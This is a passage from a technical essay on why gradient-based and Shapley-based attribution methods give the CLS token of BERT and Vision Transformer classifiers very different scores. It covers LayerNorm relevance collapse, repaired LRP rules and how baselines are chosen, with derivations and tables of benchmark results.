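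### What LayerNorm does to the score

The signed score $h^\top \partial y_c/\partial h$ is the rate at which the logit changes when the whole vector $h$ is stretched to $(1+t)h$. LayerNorm undoes almost all stretching, so this rate is close to zero. To see how close, let $V$ be the variance of the vector's entries and $\tilde h$ the vector minus its mean. The normalised form of the stretched vector is

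$$z(t) = \frac{(1+t)\,\tilde h}{\sqrt{\epsilon + (1+t)^2 V}}$$

and its derivative at $t=0$ is

$$z'(0) = \frac{\tilde h}{\sqrt{\epsilon+V}} - \frac{V\,\tilde h}{(\epsilon+V)^{3/2}} = \left(1 - \frac{V}{\epsilon+V}\right) z$$

The signed scores on the two sides of LayerNorm are therefore related by

$$s_{\text{before}} = \left(1 - \frac{V}{\epsilon+V}\right) s_{\text{after}}$$

BERT's code sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$, so with a variance of 1, a signed score of 4.0 just after LayerNorm corresponds to $4 \times 10^{-12}$ just before it. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse".

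Their paper describes the averages in LayerNorm as running over the input tokens. In BERT and the Vision Transformer, they run over the entries of a single token's vector, so the result holds for each token separately and not just for the total. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *HiLRP*, where any normalisation step that their software failed to replace set every token's relevance to exactly zero without raising an error.

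Passing the gradient back through LayerNorm reduces the signed score to 0, but not the norm score. For example, the vector $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so LayerNorm leaves it unchanged. If the gradient just after LayerNorm is $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, the signed score and the norm score are both 2 at that point. Passing the gradient back through LayerNorm gives $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, and multiplying this elementwise by the vector gives $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ again. The signed score is then 0, and the norm score is about 1.4.

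The consequences for CLS follow from the proposition by derivation; they are not measurements. They are easiest to see in a Vision Transformer with a linear head, which normalises the stream once more before the readout:

| Where the score is taken | Signed score of CLS | Signed score of a patch |
|---|---|---|
| After the final LayerNorm | Logit minus bias | 0 |
| Before the final LayerNorm | Almost 0 | 0 |
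| Stream entering the last block | Can be large, with either sign | Almost 0 |
| Normalised copy entering the last attention step | Only what passes through attention | All that passes through attention |

Measuring before the final LayerNorm instead of after it thus removes the only bar, that of CLS, from a chart of signed scores, although CLS still appears in a chart of gradient norms. One block earlier, a patch can affect the logit only through the normalised copy of its vector, so its signed score on the residual stream also falls to nearly zero. That would explain why Brocki and colleagues got far better saliency maps from normalised tokens.

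When attention in the last block brings in evidence for "positive", the CLS vector entering that block can get a negative score for "positive". Suppose the block has an attention step but no feed-forward step. Scaling up the old CLS vector shrinks the attention output's share of their sum, because the final LayerNorm brings the sum back to standard size. Scaling the whole sum has almost no effect, so the signed score of the old CLS vector is almost exactly minus that of the attention output.

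BERT's layer outputs come just after a LayerNorm, so a signed chart of the last layer's output avoids the collapse. A chart of the input embeddings does not, because BERT also normalises the sum of the word, position and segment vectors before the first layer. Signed gradient × input at that sum is almost zero for every token. The score for the word vector alone can be sizeable, but the three vectors have the same gradient, so their scores must still cancel. The bar for CLS would then be the negative of the combined score of its position and segment vectors. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues on more general grounds that explanations of transformers wrongly omit attribution to positions.

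### What attention adds

In the notation of the first view, $a_j$ is the weight CLS places on token $j$, $r_j$ is the match between the two, $u_j$ is what the token would add to the logit at full attention, and $\bar u$ is what the head actually adds. Bias terms aside, signed scores go back from the head by three routes:

- Through the values, token $j$ gets $a_j u_j$. These amounts sum to $\bar u$, the head's whole contribution.
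- Through the keys, token $j$ gets $a_j(u_j - \bar u)\,r_j$.
- Through the query, CLS gets the sum of all the key amounts over again.

The total is

$$\sum_i s_i = \bar u + 2\sum_j a_j (u_j - \bar u)\,r_j = \bar u + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_a(r, u)$$

where the covariance treats the attention weights as probabilities. Ali and colleagues prove this for all positions at once, under the assumption that the matches and the token vectors average to zero. The assumption is not needed for the covariance form, since the two extra sums in their proof are covariances without it. They expect the term to be nonzero in practice because the matches are themselves computed from the token vectors.

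The covariance is positive when the head attends most to the tokens that most favour the class, which is what one would hope for in a trained classifier. In the last layer, half of this surplus goes to CLS, because no other position's query affects the output. (In earlier layers, the other positions' queries take shares of their own.)

Suppose CLS can attend to only two words, "superb" and "The". Their matches are 1.39 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Let $u$ be 5 for "superb" and 0 for "The", so the head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 to the logit. "Superb" gets a score of 4.0 through its value and about 1.1 through its key, and CLS gets another 1.1 through its query. The scores total 6.2, about 55% more than the head actually contributes.

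The covariance is zero when a head puts all its attention on one token. It can be nonzero in BERT's last layer, where attention from CLS is spread over many tokens. *What Does BERT Look At?* measured the entropy of that attention at 3.89 nats, the same as uniform attention over about 49 tokens.

The query's share is less clearly an error. If the CLS query were zero, the weights in the example would be 0.5 each and the head would add only 2.5, so the query makes a difference of 1.5. Zeroing the keys has the same effect. Gradient × activation gives the query and the keys each full credit for their joint effect, as it does for the factors of any product (see the fourth view). One can object to this double counting and still think that CLS deserves part of the credit for determining where the head attends.

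### The repair and its tests

Ali and colleagues correct the score by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm factor $1/\sqrt{\epsilon+V}$ as constants when they compute the gradient. Scores then go back through attention only via the values, and none reach the query. Holding the LayerNorm factor constant makes the operation linear, so the signed score is the same before and after it. The code calls `detach()` in each attention head and each LayerNorm, then computes ordinary gradient × input. The model's predictions don't change, and the computation is slightly faster.

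They first checked conservation on a sentiment classifier for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and on an image model that reads handwritten digits as graphs. For each example, they compared the output with the sum of the scores over the input embeddings. The sums of the repaired scores followed the output much more closely than those from plain gradient × input, with small gaps that probably come from bias terms. On the digits, the plain gradient × input sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

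Conservation is a weak test on its own, though. The last-layer chart of the first view conserves perfectly and reveals nothing about the sentence. So the ranking of the inputs needs a test too. Ali and colleagues started from a text made up entirely of unknown-word tokens, restored the real tokens from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded the probability of the correct class at each step. A larger area under this curve means that the method found the useful tokens sooner. For graphs they added nodes in the same way. They ran nine datasets, of which these are three (BACE is a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit an enzyme):

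| Score | SST-2 | IMDB reviews | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.624 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 |
| Attention repaired | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 |
| LayerNorm repaired | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 |
| Both repaired | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 |

On SST-2, the LayerNorm repair alone gives 0.060 of the 0.061 gain. The attention repair by itself makes the scores on IMDB and BACE slightly worse. The attention repair does better in the other test, which removes the least relevant tokens first and measures how far the logits move. In that test, the error on SST-2 is 2.10 for gradient × input, 1.78 with the LayerNorm repair and 1.56 with both repairs. Removing tokens in random order gives an error of 3.97.

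The full repair beat gradient × input on all nine datasets in both tests, which is good evidence that gradient × input misranks inputs. The evidence about CLS is indirect, because the tests measure the ranking of all inputs together and the paper gives no separate score for CLS before or after the repair.

### Later rules

The repair left some components unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations had no rule for the feed-forward blocks, whose activation functions also break conservation. This omission may worsen the attributions. *LibraGrad* (2024) tested its own corrected gradients on MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, so attention can't cause the distortion there. On a perturbation score where a random ranking gets 49.8, gradient × input got 61.8, the rule of Ali and colleagues 67.3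 and the corrected version 79.3. MLP-Mixer has no CLS token either, so the result concerns gradient × input in general.

The treatment of attention is the main point of dispute. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, objects to discarding the attention weights. As You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its rules, it gives half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the weights. It then passes the weights' half back through a linear approximation of the softmax, and splits what is left equally between query and key. In the example with "superb" and "The", the three methods give:

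| Method | "Superb" | CLS, through its query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 5.1 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Ali and colleagues | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| AttnLRP | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

The head adds 4.0, so only the rule that ignores the query conserves the total here. Nishankar and colleagues found the same tendency in trained image models, where AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance and fixed attention kept 0.82. But on a standard Vision Transformer, the softmax rule was better at placing relevance on the object. They still chose fixed attention, and they attribute its lower localisation score to not double-counting what they call the "CLS-attention shortcut". Theirs is one of the few papers that connect the choice of rule to CLS, but they don't report how much the choice affects the token's own score.

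You et al. fine-tuned BERT on two text datasets, SST and IMDB, and compared each method with leave-one-out scores, a form of occlusion. The average correlation on SST was 0.52 for LRP with fixed attention weights, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On IMDB, the two LRP rules were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Fixing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST in a test that removed tokens cumulatively (0.83 against 0.79), so the ranking of the two rules depends on the test. The study did not include plain gradient × input.

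You et al. also show that AttnLRP can give different scores to two programs that compute the same function. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. A program that multiplies $x_1x_2$ first gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies $x_2x_3$ first gives them 12, 6 and 6. In two small attention networks without softmax, identical except for the order of multiplication, the correlation between the scores was only 0.79. Ordinary gradients are the same for both programs. A defender of the first view could fairly say that the repairs replace a definite mathematical quantity with one that depends on how the code is written.

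Still, other methods have adopted the LayerNorm repair. *RelP* (2025) uses it to trace which internal components of a language model produce a behaviour, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes another recent method, DAVE, that holds both the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics constant.

Integrated gradients can conserve the total without changing the gradients. *LIG* (2026) applies it to each module of a transformer, replacing LRP's conservation rule with the guarantee that scores sum to the change in output. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compute it at every layer and combine it with gradients of the attention weights. The guarantee holds for the exact integral, but LayerNorm can make the numerical approximation fail. If a vector goes straight into a LayerNorm and its baseline is zero, the normalised vector reaches nearly its full size within about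 the first hundred-thousandth of the path (with a variance of 1 and BERT's $\epsilon$). A sum over 50 evenly spaced points misses that stretch and gives a total close to zero.

Another approach, *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024), avoids the layers where scores are poor. It sums signed gradient × activation from the middle layer onward, because maps that start from the first layers of a Vision Transformer are noisy. This fits the idea that distortion builds up as scores pass back through more components, though the paper did not isolate the cause. A drawback for CLS is that the method keeps the layers in which the readout favours CLS most.

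### Large activations and attention sinks

A product can also be large because the activation is large. Just before a LayerNorm, multiplying a vector by 10 divides its gradient by 10, so the products stay the same. But adding a constant to every entry can change the products. If we add 100 to every entry of $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, LayerNorm subtracts the 100 again and the logit does not change. The gradient is still $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, but the products are now $(101, 0, -101, 0)$ and the norm score rises from 1.4 to about 143. The signed score remains zero. The norm score can therefore be large because of a part of the vector that LayerNorm removes.

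Trained transformers contain tokens with extreme vectors. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studied them in CLIP and DINOv2, two large image models. In the middle layers, about two or three tokens per image develop exceptionally long vectors and then become attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention from all the other tokens. When these tokens were masked, other tokens' vectors grew and those tokens became sinks instead.

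Lu and colleagues searched for sinks only among the image patches, and counted a patch as a sink when CLS attended to it at least as much as CLS attended to itself. They argue that sinks in the later layers slightly hinder CLS from collecting information. They did not compute gradient scores. If long vectors inflate the product in these models, the scores of sink patches would rise first, which would lower the rank of CLS. Large activations are therefore a plausible source of misleading bars, but there is little evidence that they cause a high CLS bar in particular.

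The gradient seems to resist this kind of inflation for BERT's separator token, SEP. *What Does BERT Look At?* ran the pre-trained model on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to SEP, which occurs twice in each passage and would receive about 1/64 of the total if attention were spread evenly. In the heads that attend to SEP, SEP itself placed over 90% of its attention on the two SEP tokens, so it was collecting very little information about the passage for other tokens to read. The paper suggests that heads attend to SEP when their function does not apply. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head most words other than nouns attend to SEP.

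The researchers then took the gradient of the pretraining loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small. Changing the amount of attention to SEP would therefore barely affect the model's predictions, which the attention weight alone does not show. So heavy attention to a token does not by itself produce a high gradient score. This evidence is limited because the gradients are for attention weights rather than token vectors, and the loss is for predicting hidden words rather than a class. The comparison also groups CLS with ordinary words.

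### Whether the repair shrinks the CLS score

Correcting for attention and LayerNorm does not change the scores after the last layer, because no rule that starts from the logit can give a nonzero score to vectors the classifier does not read.

The repair increases the signed score of CLS just before a LayerNorm, replacing a value close to zero with the full score from just after the LayerNorm. In a Vision Transformer, this restores the CLS bar that would otherwise be missing from a chart of signed scores taken before the final LayerNorm.

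One layer back, the effect of the repair depends on the sentence. The repair removes what CLS gets through its query, which was 1.1 in the two-word example, but it also removes what the words get through their keys. It leaves the residual connection intact, and that connection is the main reason CLS leads in the first view. In the 100-token example from that section, CLS had a score of about 1 and "superb" had about 0.3, of which 0.2 came through its key. With fixed attention weights, "superb" keeps only 0.1, and the lead of CLS grows from a little over 3:1 to 10:1.

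No published comparison seems to report the CLS score of a trained classifier before and after the repair. The repair is unlikely to reduce the score to zero, even at the input, because the CLS embedding passes information to any token that attends to it, and this route still receives credit when attention is held fixed. Ali and colleagues give good reason to distrust the height of the CLS bar, and especially any signed score taken just before a LayerNorm, but they give no argument for the zero on the Shapley chart.

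## Third view: a token that never changes should get no credit

On this view, CLS should get zero on the Shapley chart because it is the same in every input. Suppose the classifier gives "The acting is superb" a logit of 4.0 for "positive" and "The acting is dreadful" a logit of −3.5. Both inputs begin with the same CLS embedding in the same position, so CLS cannot explain why one sentence comes out positive and the other negative.

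A Shapley calculation makes this exact, with the second sentence supplying the values that stand for absence in the first. It turns the second sentence into the first one token at a time and averages each token's effect over all orders. Replacing CLS with CLS doesn't change the output, so CLS scores zero regardless of the model's weights or how steep the gradient is at its embedding. "The", "acting" and "is" also score zero because the two sentences share them, and "superb" receives the full difference of 7.5. "Acting" could get a nonzero score if the second sentence were different, but CLS would still score zero because it is in every sentence.

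The final CLS vector differs between the two sentences only because their words differ. The first view relies on this difference, but on the third view, giving CLS a score would treat an intermediate result of the computation as if it were part of the input.

### Two ways to get a zero

In practice the absent values usually come from a neutral token, not from a second sentence. CLS can then get its zero in two ways. The analyst can leave it off the list of players, in which case it has no Shapley value at all, and software that prints a number for every token has to fill one in. Or the analyst can list CLS as a player but keep it in the input even for coalitions that don't include it. Then

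$$v(S \cup \{\mathrm{CLS}\}) = v(S) \quad \text{for every } S$$

and every difference in Shapley's formula is zero, which makes CLS a null player. The words get the same scores either way, because adding a null player to a game does not change anyone else's share. A chart therefore cannot reveal which convention the analyst used.

It is tempting to add that the influence of CLS sits in the base value, but this is only partly right. Suppose there were some way to withhold CLS. The output then breaks down into *dividends*, one for each group of tokens. The dividend $d(T)$ of a group $T$ is the part of the output that appears only when all of $T$ is present, after subtracting the dividends of the smaller groups within it. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the group's members, so CLS would get

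$$\phi_{\mathrm{CLS}} = \sum_{T} \frac{d(T \cup \{\mathrm{CLS}\})}{|T|+1}$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of words, including the empty set. If CLS stays in every input instead, its solo dividend $d(\{\mathrm{CLS}\})$ becomes part of the base value, and the words alone receive all the dividends they would have shared with it. The base value thus holds what CLS does when every word is withheld. Whatever CLS and "superb" do together is in the score of "superb".

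The base value contains the effects of bias terms, position vectors, SEP and the tokens that replace the words, as well as the effect of CLS. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial notebook, explains two film reviews with the same classifier and gets base values of −0.253 and −0.156. When fully masked, both reviews begin with the same CLS token and should differ only in their number of mask tokens.

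### CLS as a bias term

In a linear model $y = w^\top x + b$, the bias $b$ has much the same status as CLS. It is the same for every input, and nobody lists it among the features. In a deep network, though, a constant can have a different effect on each input. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret worked out how to account for this in 2019 with a method called FullGrad. Take a network made of linear layers and ReLUs (functions that set negative values to zero). Doubling its input together with all its biases doubles its output, and scaling them by any other positive factor scales the output in the same way. It follows that

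$$f(x) = x^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

The first term is signed gradient × input, and the second sums the biases' contributions. Each $b_k$ is fixed, but its gradient depends on which ReLUs are active, so its contribution varies with the input. The equation is not exact for a transformer, because softmax and LayerNorm do not scale in this way.

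The CLS embedding is also a learned constant, and its signed score at the input, $x_{\mathrm{CLS}}^\top\,\partial y_c/\partial x_{\mathrm{CLS}}$, has the form of a bias term. This supports the third view insofar as CLS should be reported separately from the words, but it doesn't justify giving CLS a score of zero. Srinivas and Fleuret objected that input gradients leave part of the output unexplained, so their method, FullGrad, adds the bias contributions to its saliency maps at the places where the biases act.

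The comparison with a bias also holds only for the CLS embedding. An ordinary bias keeps its value throughout the computation, but the vector at the CLS position takes in information from the other tokens, starting in the first layer.

### What the software does

SHAP's text masker, the component that hides tokens, has seven positions for the five-token sentence "I like this movie." The other two positions must be for CLS and SEP, so the software lists them as players. By default, the masker replaces hidden words with mask tokens and outputs text, which the model's tokenizer then processes again. In SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, each masked string goes through the tokenizer's encoding function, which adds the special tokens by default, so CLS is in the input for every coalition.

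*shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a walk-through of SHAP's code on the Chinese developer site CSDN, prints the intermediate results for "What a great movie! if you have no taste." With every token switched off, the model receives eleven mask tokens and gives "positive" a probability of 0.334. Switching on only CLS changes neither the text the model receives nor the probability. CLS and SEP both score exactly zero, while "great" and "movie" each score 3.89. The source is a personal blog post about SHAP versions 0.39 and 0.40, but readers can easily check its explanation against the printed output.

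The zero credit for CLS is less reliable for long texts. For text classifiers, SHAP arranges the tokens in a tree of phrases and divides the credit down the tree. This gives Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for grouped players. In the versions the walk-through covers, SHAP stops after about 250 model evaluations by default and splits any credit still unassigned within a phrase equally among its tokens, including CLS if it is in that phrase.

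CLS seems to get credit in SHAP's own notebook even though it cannot change the output of any coalition. One of the two film reviews begins with "Worth", and the unlabelled position just before that word, where CLS sits, has a score of 0.314. That is about 8% of the 4.14 difference between the output and the base value.

The ferret library, which uses SHAP's explainer, would hide this. Its source code starts every score at zero and copies SHAP values only to non-special tokens. Any credit SHAP assigned to CLS or SEP is lost, and the remaining scores no longer add up to the output minus the base value.

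Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch, lets the analyst choose whether to keep CLS fixed. Its default baseline is zero, which is the padding token's ID when the inputs are BERT token IDs. Unless the analyst supplies a different baseline, Captum replaces CLS with padding along with the words.

### Withholding image patches

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) proposes ViT Shapley, in which only the 196 image patches are players. To withhold a patch, the method sets its attention score with every query to a large negative number before the softmax in every layer, so its attention weight becomes zero and no other token receives information from it. CLS stays in every coalition. When all the patches are withheld, the model's output depends only on the CLS token and the learned weights, so the base value in this game is close to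 the one described in the simple version of the third view.

An ordinary Vision Transformer has never had to classify an image with most of its patches missing. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random sets of patches withheld, and train it to match the original model's predictions on the full images. The best possible copy, $g$, satisfies

$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid x_S\right]$$

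which is the original model's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches $x_S$. With no patches visible, this is the average prediction over the whole dataset. Fine-tuning thus trains the model to produce that average from CLS when it has nothing else to go on.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible with 196 players. Covert and colleagues instead train a second Vision Transformer to estimate the values of all the patches in a single pass. Its estimates were as accurate as those SHAP's sampling procedure produces with about 120,000 model evaluations. This explainer network also has a CLS token, which they keep because removing it from a pre-trained network hurts performance, but they discard its output.

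They compared the method with gradient methods on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and MURA, a set of X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The insertion test adds patches from the highest score to the lowest and measures the area under the class probability curve, so higher is better. The deletion test removes patches in the same order and measures the same area, so lower is better.

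| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 |
| Plain gradients | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |

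ViT Shapley has the best result in every column, and its lead is largest on deletion. A third test correlates the summed scores of random sets of patches with the drop in probability when those patches are removed. On ImageNette, the methods score almost the same on this test for the true class, with 0.711 for ViT Shapley and 0.705 for LRP. For the other classes, ViT Shapley gets 0.672, integrated gradients 0.294, and the rest of the gradient methods about −0.68. Covert and colleagues observe that the competing methods often produce similar maps for every class.

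The tests favour ViT Shapley somewhat, because they remove patches from the same fine-tuned classifier whose behaviour the Shapley values describe. When the researchers instead retrained classifiers on images with the top patches deleted, several other methods did better. They put this down to the shape and position of the deleted area, which can reveal the object. When they retrained the classifiers without position embeddings, ViT Shapley again did best with only a few patches missing.

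The tests are good evidence that Shapley scores rank patches well, but none of them withholds CLS, so they don't test the method's assumption that CLS gets zero credit.

### Integrated gradients and the CLS baseline

Integrated gradients also gives CLS a score of exactly zero at the input embeddings whenever the baseline keeps CLS in place, even though it is a gradient method. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the Alibi library, uses a baseline that replaces the words with padding and leaves the special tokens unchanged. The tutorial notes that this guarantees the special tokens a score of 0 at the embedding layer.

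The tutorial's code also counts the token for unknown words as special. In one of the tutorial's film reviews, that token replaces the adjective in "his performance was quite …" and scores zero only because the baseline keeps it. The third view does not justify this zero, since an unknown word does not occur in every input.

If the baseline is all zeros, the signed score of CLS becomes

$$x_{\mathrm{CLS}}^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_{\mathrm{CLS}}}\,d\alpha$$

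and an all-padding baseline puts $x_{\mathrm{CLS}} - x_{\mathrm{PAD}}$ in front of the corresponding integral. Nothing now forces the score to be zero. It can be large if the output is sensitive to the CLS embedding along the path, although the formula doesn't settle how large it is in a trained classifier.

The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of baseline. Seldon points out that the user can compute the scores at any layer. Suppose we keep CLS in the baseline and apply integrated gradients to the output of the last layer. The CLS vector there differs between the sentence and the baseline because it has absorbed information from different words. If the classifier reads only CLS, no other token has a gradient at that layer, so CLS gets all of $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. Changing only the layer has raised the CLS share from zero to 100%.

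So CLS scores zero when the comparison holds its vector fixed, whether or not the method uses gradients. This is true of both SHAP and integrated gradients. Zafar and colleagues use the same symbol, $\phi_0$, for the model's output on the empty input in SHAP and on the baseline in integrated gradients.

### Making CLS a player

A defender of the first view could reply that the game is rigged, since CLS scores zero only because nobody ever takes it away. To take it away, the analyst has to work with token IDs, embeddings or attention weights, because the tokenizer puts CLS back into any text. There are at least four ways to do it, and they leave the readout in different states:

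| How CLS is withheld | What the classifier reads | What the CLS score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Set its embedding to zero | The first position, which still collects information from the words | The learned embedding against an empty one |
| Replace it with the mask token | The first position, as above | The CLS embedding against the mask embedding |
| Block attention to it | The CLS position, with its residual path intact | What other tokens take from CLS |
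| Delete it | The first word, in BERT's code | A change of readout position |

If the CLS embedding is set to zero, BERT still adds the position and segment vectors, and the first position still attends to the words in every layer. The final vector there can therefore still carry a good deal of information about the sentence. The score measures only the effect of the starting value at the CLS position, because the position still gathers information from the words. The same is true when the mask token replaces CLS, although the model was at least trained on the mask embedding, in positions other than the first.

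In ViT Shapley, blocking attention to a patch removes it from the prediction completely, because the patch affects the prediction only through the tokens that attend to it. The same block would leave CLS in the prediction, because the classifier reads the CLS position directly. The word tokens would no longer receive information from CLS, but CLS could still attend to them and pass the result to the classifier.

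Deleting CLS makes the classifier read the next token instead, because BERT's code passes whatever vector is in the first position to the pooler. In "The acting is superb", the classifier would read "The", and every word would move forward by one position. The analyst could instead treat an input without CLS as having no prediction of its own and assign it the base value. No word then has any effect unless CLS is present, so CLS has a share in every dividend. If the words' effects simply add up, CLS gets half of the total.

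The Shapley score of CLS can therefore range from close to zero to half the difference between the output and the base value, even when the model and the sentence stay the same. Deletion is less arbitrary with a readout that averages the final vectors. Covert and colleagues note that the average can be taken over the remaining tokens.

### Inputs the model has never seen

CLS is in every input that BERT and the Vision Transformer are trained on. An input without it is unlike anything they have learned to classify, so the output may reflect how the network extrapolates and be poor evidence of what CLS normally does. This is a serious objection to all four methods in the table.

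The same problem affects words and patches to a lesser degree. In SHAP's notebook, the classifier gives "I like this movie." a logit of 5.16 for "positive". Replacing "like this" with two mask tokens lowers it to 0.60, but replacing the phrase with three dots, which SHAP uses for tokenizers that have no mask token, lowers it only to 4.22. The same two words therefore contribute 4.56 or 0.94, depending on the replacement. Seldon's baseline keeps the attention mask of the original sentence, so the model attends to padding tokens that it would normally ignore.

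Covert and colleagues measured the effect for images by masking attention before and after the softmax, zeroing pixels, zeroing embeddings and pasting in patches from other images. Most of these methods worked well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. With more missing, the predictions drifted from those for the full image unless the classifier had been fine-tuned on incomplete images. After fine-tuning, masking attention and zeroing pixels worked about equally well.

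The obvious reply to the objection is therefore to fine-tune the classifier with CLS withheld at random too. This would make inputs without CLS familiar, but it would also bring back the zero. The ideal fine-tuned copy returns the average prediction given whatever is visible, and seeing a token that is in every input adds no information:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid x_S, \mathrm{CLS}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid x_S\right]$$

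The copy gives the same output with and without CLS, so CLS is a null player again. Another common remedy is to switch a token off by replacing it with a sampled token. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes this method and gives the example of swapping place names for other place names, which keeps the sentence plausible but changes the interpretation. If the replacement for CLS is sampled from the first position of other inputs, it is always CLS, so the output does not change and CLS is still a null player.

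This is the best argument for the third view, since CLS still gets zero when it is a genuine player and the model can handle its absence. But the zero depends only on the format of the data, so it would be the same for a classifier that reads only CLS and for one that ignores it. With fine-tuning, the score describes a copy of the model that has learned to work without CLS, so it cannot show how much the original classifier relies on the token.

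## Fourth view: the two scores answer different questions

The fourth view is that the two charts measure different things and so do not conflict. A gradient measures how the logit responds to small changes in the vectors of one run. A Shapley value averages the effect of supplying a token over many altered inputs, most of them far from the original sentence. A token can therefore score high on one and zero on the other even when both calculations are correct.

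Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, prove that the length of the gradient at a token's embedding gives the largest change in a chosen output that a small perturbation of fixed size can cause. If that length is 1.5 for CLS, moving its embedding by 0.01 changes the logit by at most about 0.015. The length doesn't measure how the logit would change if CLS were removed. It also depends on the chosen output, and Liu and colleagues compute separate scores for one word's logit, the whole predicted distribution and the model's confidence. When they removed tokens from the inputs of six language models, the last two scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

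### An additive classifier

Take a classifier whose embeddings are single numbers: 2 for CLS, and 1 and −1 for two words. CLS attends to the three tokens with fixed weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the residual path adds its own value once more. The output is

$$y = 2 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 3.1$$

The gradients are 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so gradient × input gives 3.0, 0.3 and −0.2. After the last layer, the CLS vector is 3.1 and the word vectors no longer affect the output.

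The Shapley values are computed with absent embeddings set to zero. If CLS stays in every input, the base value is 3.0 and the words get 0.3 and −0.2. If CLS is a player, the base value is 0 and CLS gets 3.0.

| Score | CLS | First word | Second word | Base value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | – |
| Gradient × activation after the last layer | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Shapley, CLS fixed | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
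| Shapley, CLS a player | 3.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

The three scores at the input agree about the words. They differ only in whether the 3.0 from CLS appears as a bar or in the base value, so a reader who has the base value loses no information. The last-layer scores differ because they are for the final vectors rather than the input vectors. Shapley values for those final vectors, with a baseline of zero, would also be 3.1, 0 and 0. In this classifier, then, the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of layer and the treatment of CLS, not from the choice between gradients and Shapley values.

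### Local and global scores

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) distinguishes local attribution, which describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, from global attribution, which describes a feature's effect compared with a baseline. Its example is a model of an investor's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so local attribution correctly ranks the second investment higher for deciding where to put the next dollar. Global attribution ranks the first higher, also correctly, because it accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000.

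This distinction seems to fit the dispute over CLS, except that Ancona and colleagues classify gradient × input in a way that is awkward for the fourth view. They call the plain gradient local, but gradient × input global, along with integrated gradients and occlusion. The \$105,000 and \$10,000 in the investment example are gradient × input scores. So the fourth view defends gradient saliency well, but gradient × input looks more like an attempt to answer the same question as the Shapley value, using only the slope at the actual input.

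In fact, one can write all the global scores as the input times an average slope. Ancona and colleagues do this for occlusion:

$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x_i \to \alpha x_i} d\alpha$$

The slope here is an average over the inputs between "token $i$ absent" and "token $i$ present", with every other token in place. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes integrated gradients and the Shapley value using a box with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them, while the Shapley value follows the edges and averages over every order in which the features can switch on. Gradient × input uses only the slope at the input's corner. If CLS is the same in the baseline and the input, the box has no width in that direction, so the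 Shapley value of CLS is zero.

### Two straight-line approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put the difference in terms of approximation. Give each token a multiplier $\xi_i$, which is 1 when the embedding is intact and 0 when it is gone, and approximate the network with

$$g(\xi) = b + \sum_i s_i\,\xi_i$$

The scores $s_i$ are the coefficients of the best fit, which depends on the altered inputs one includes and on how one measures the error:

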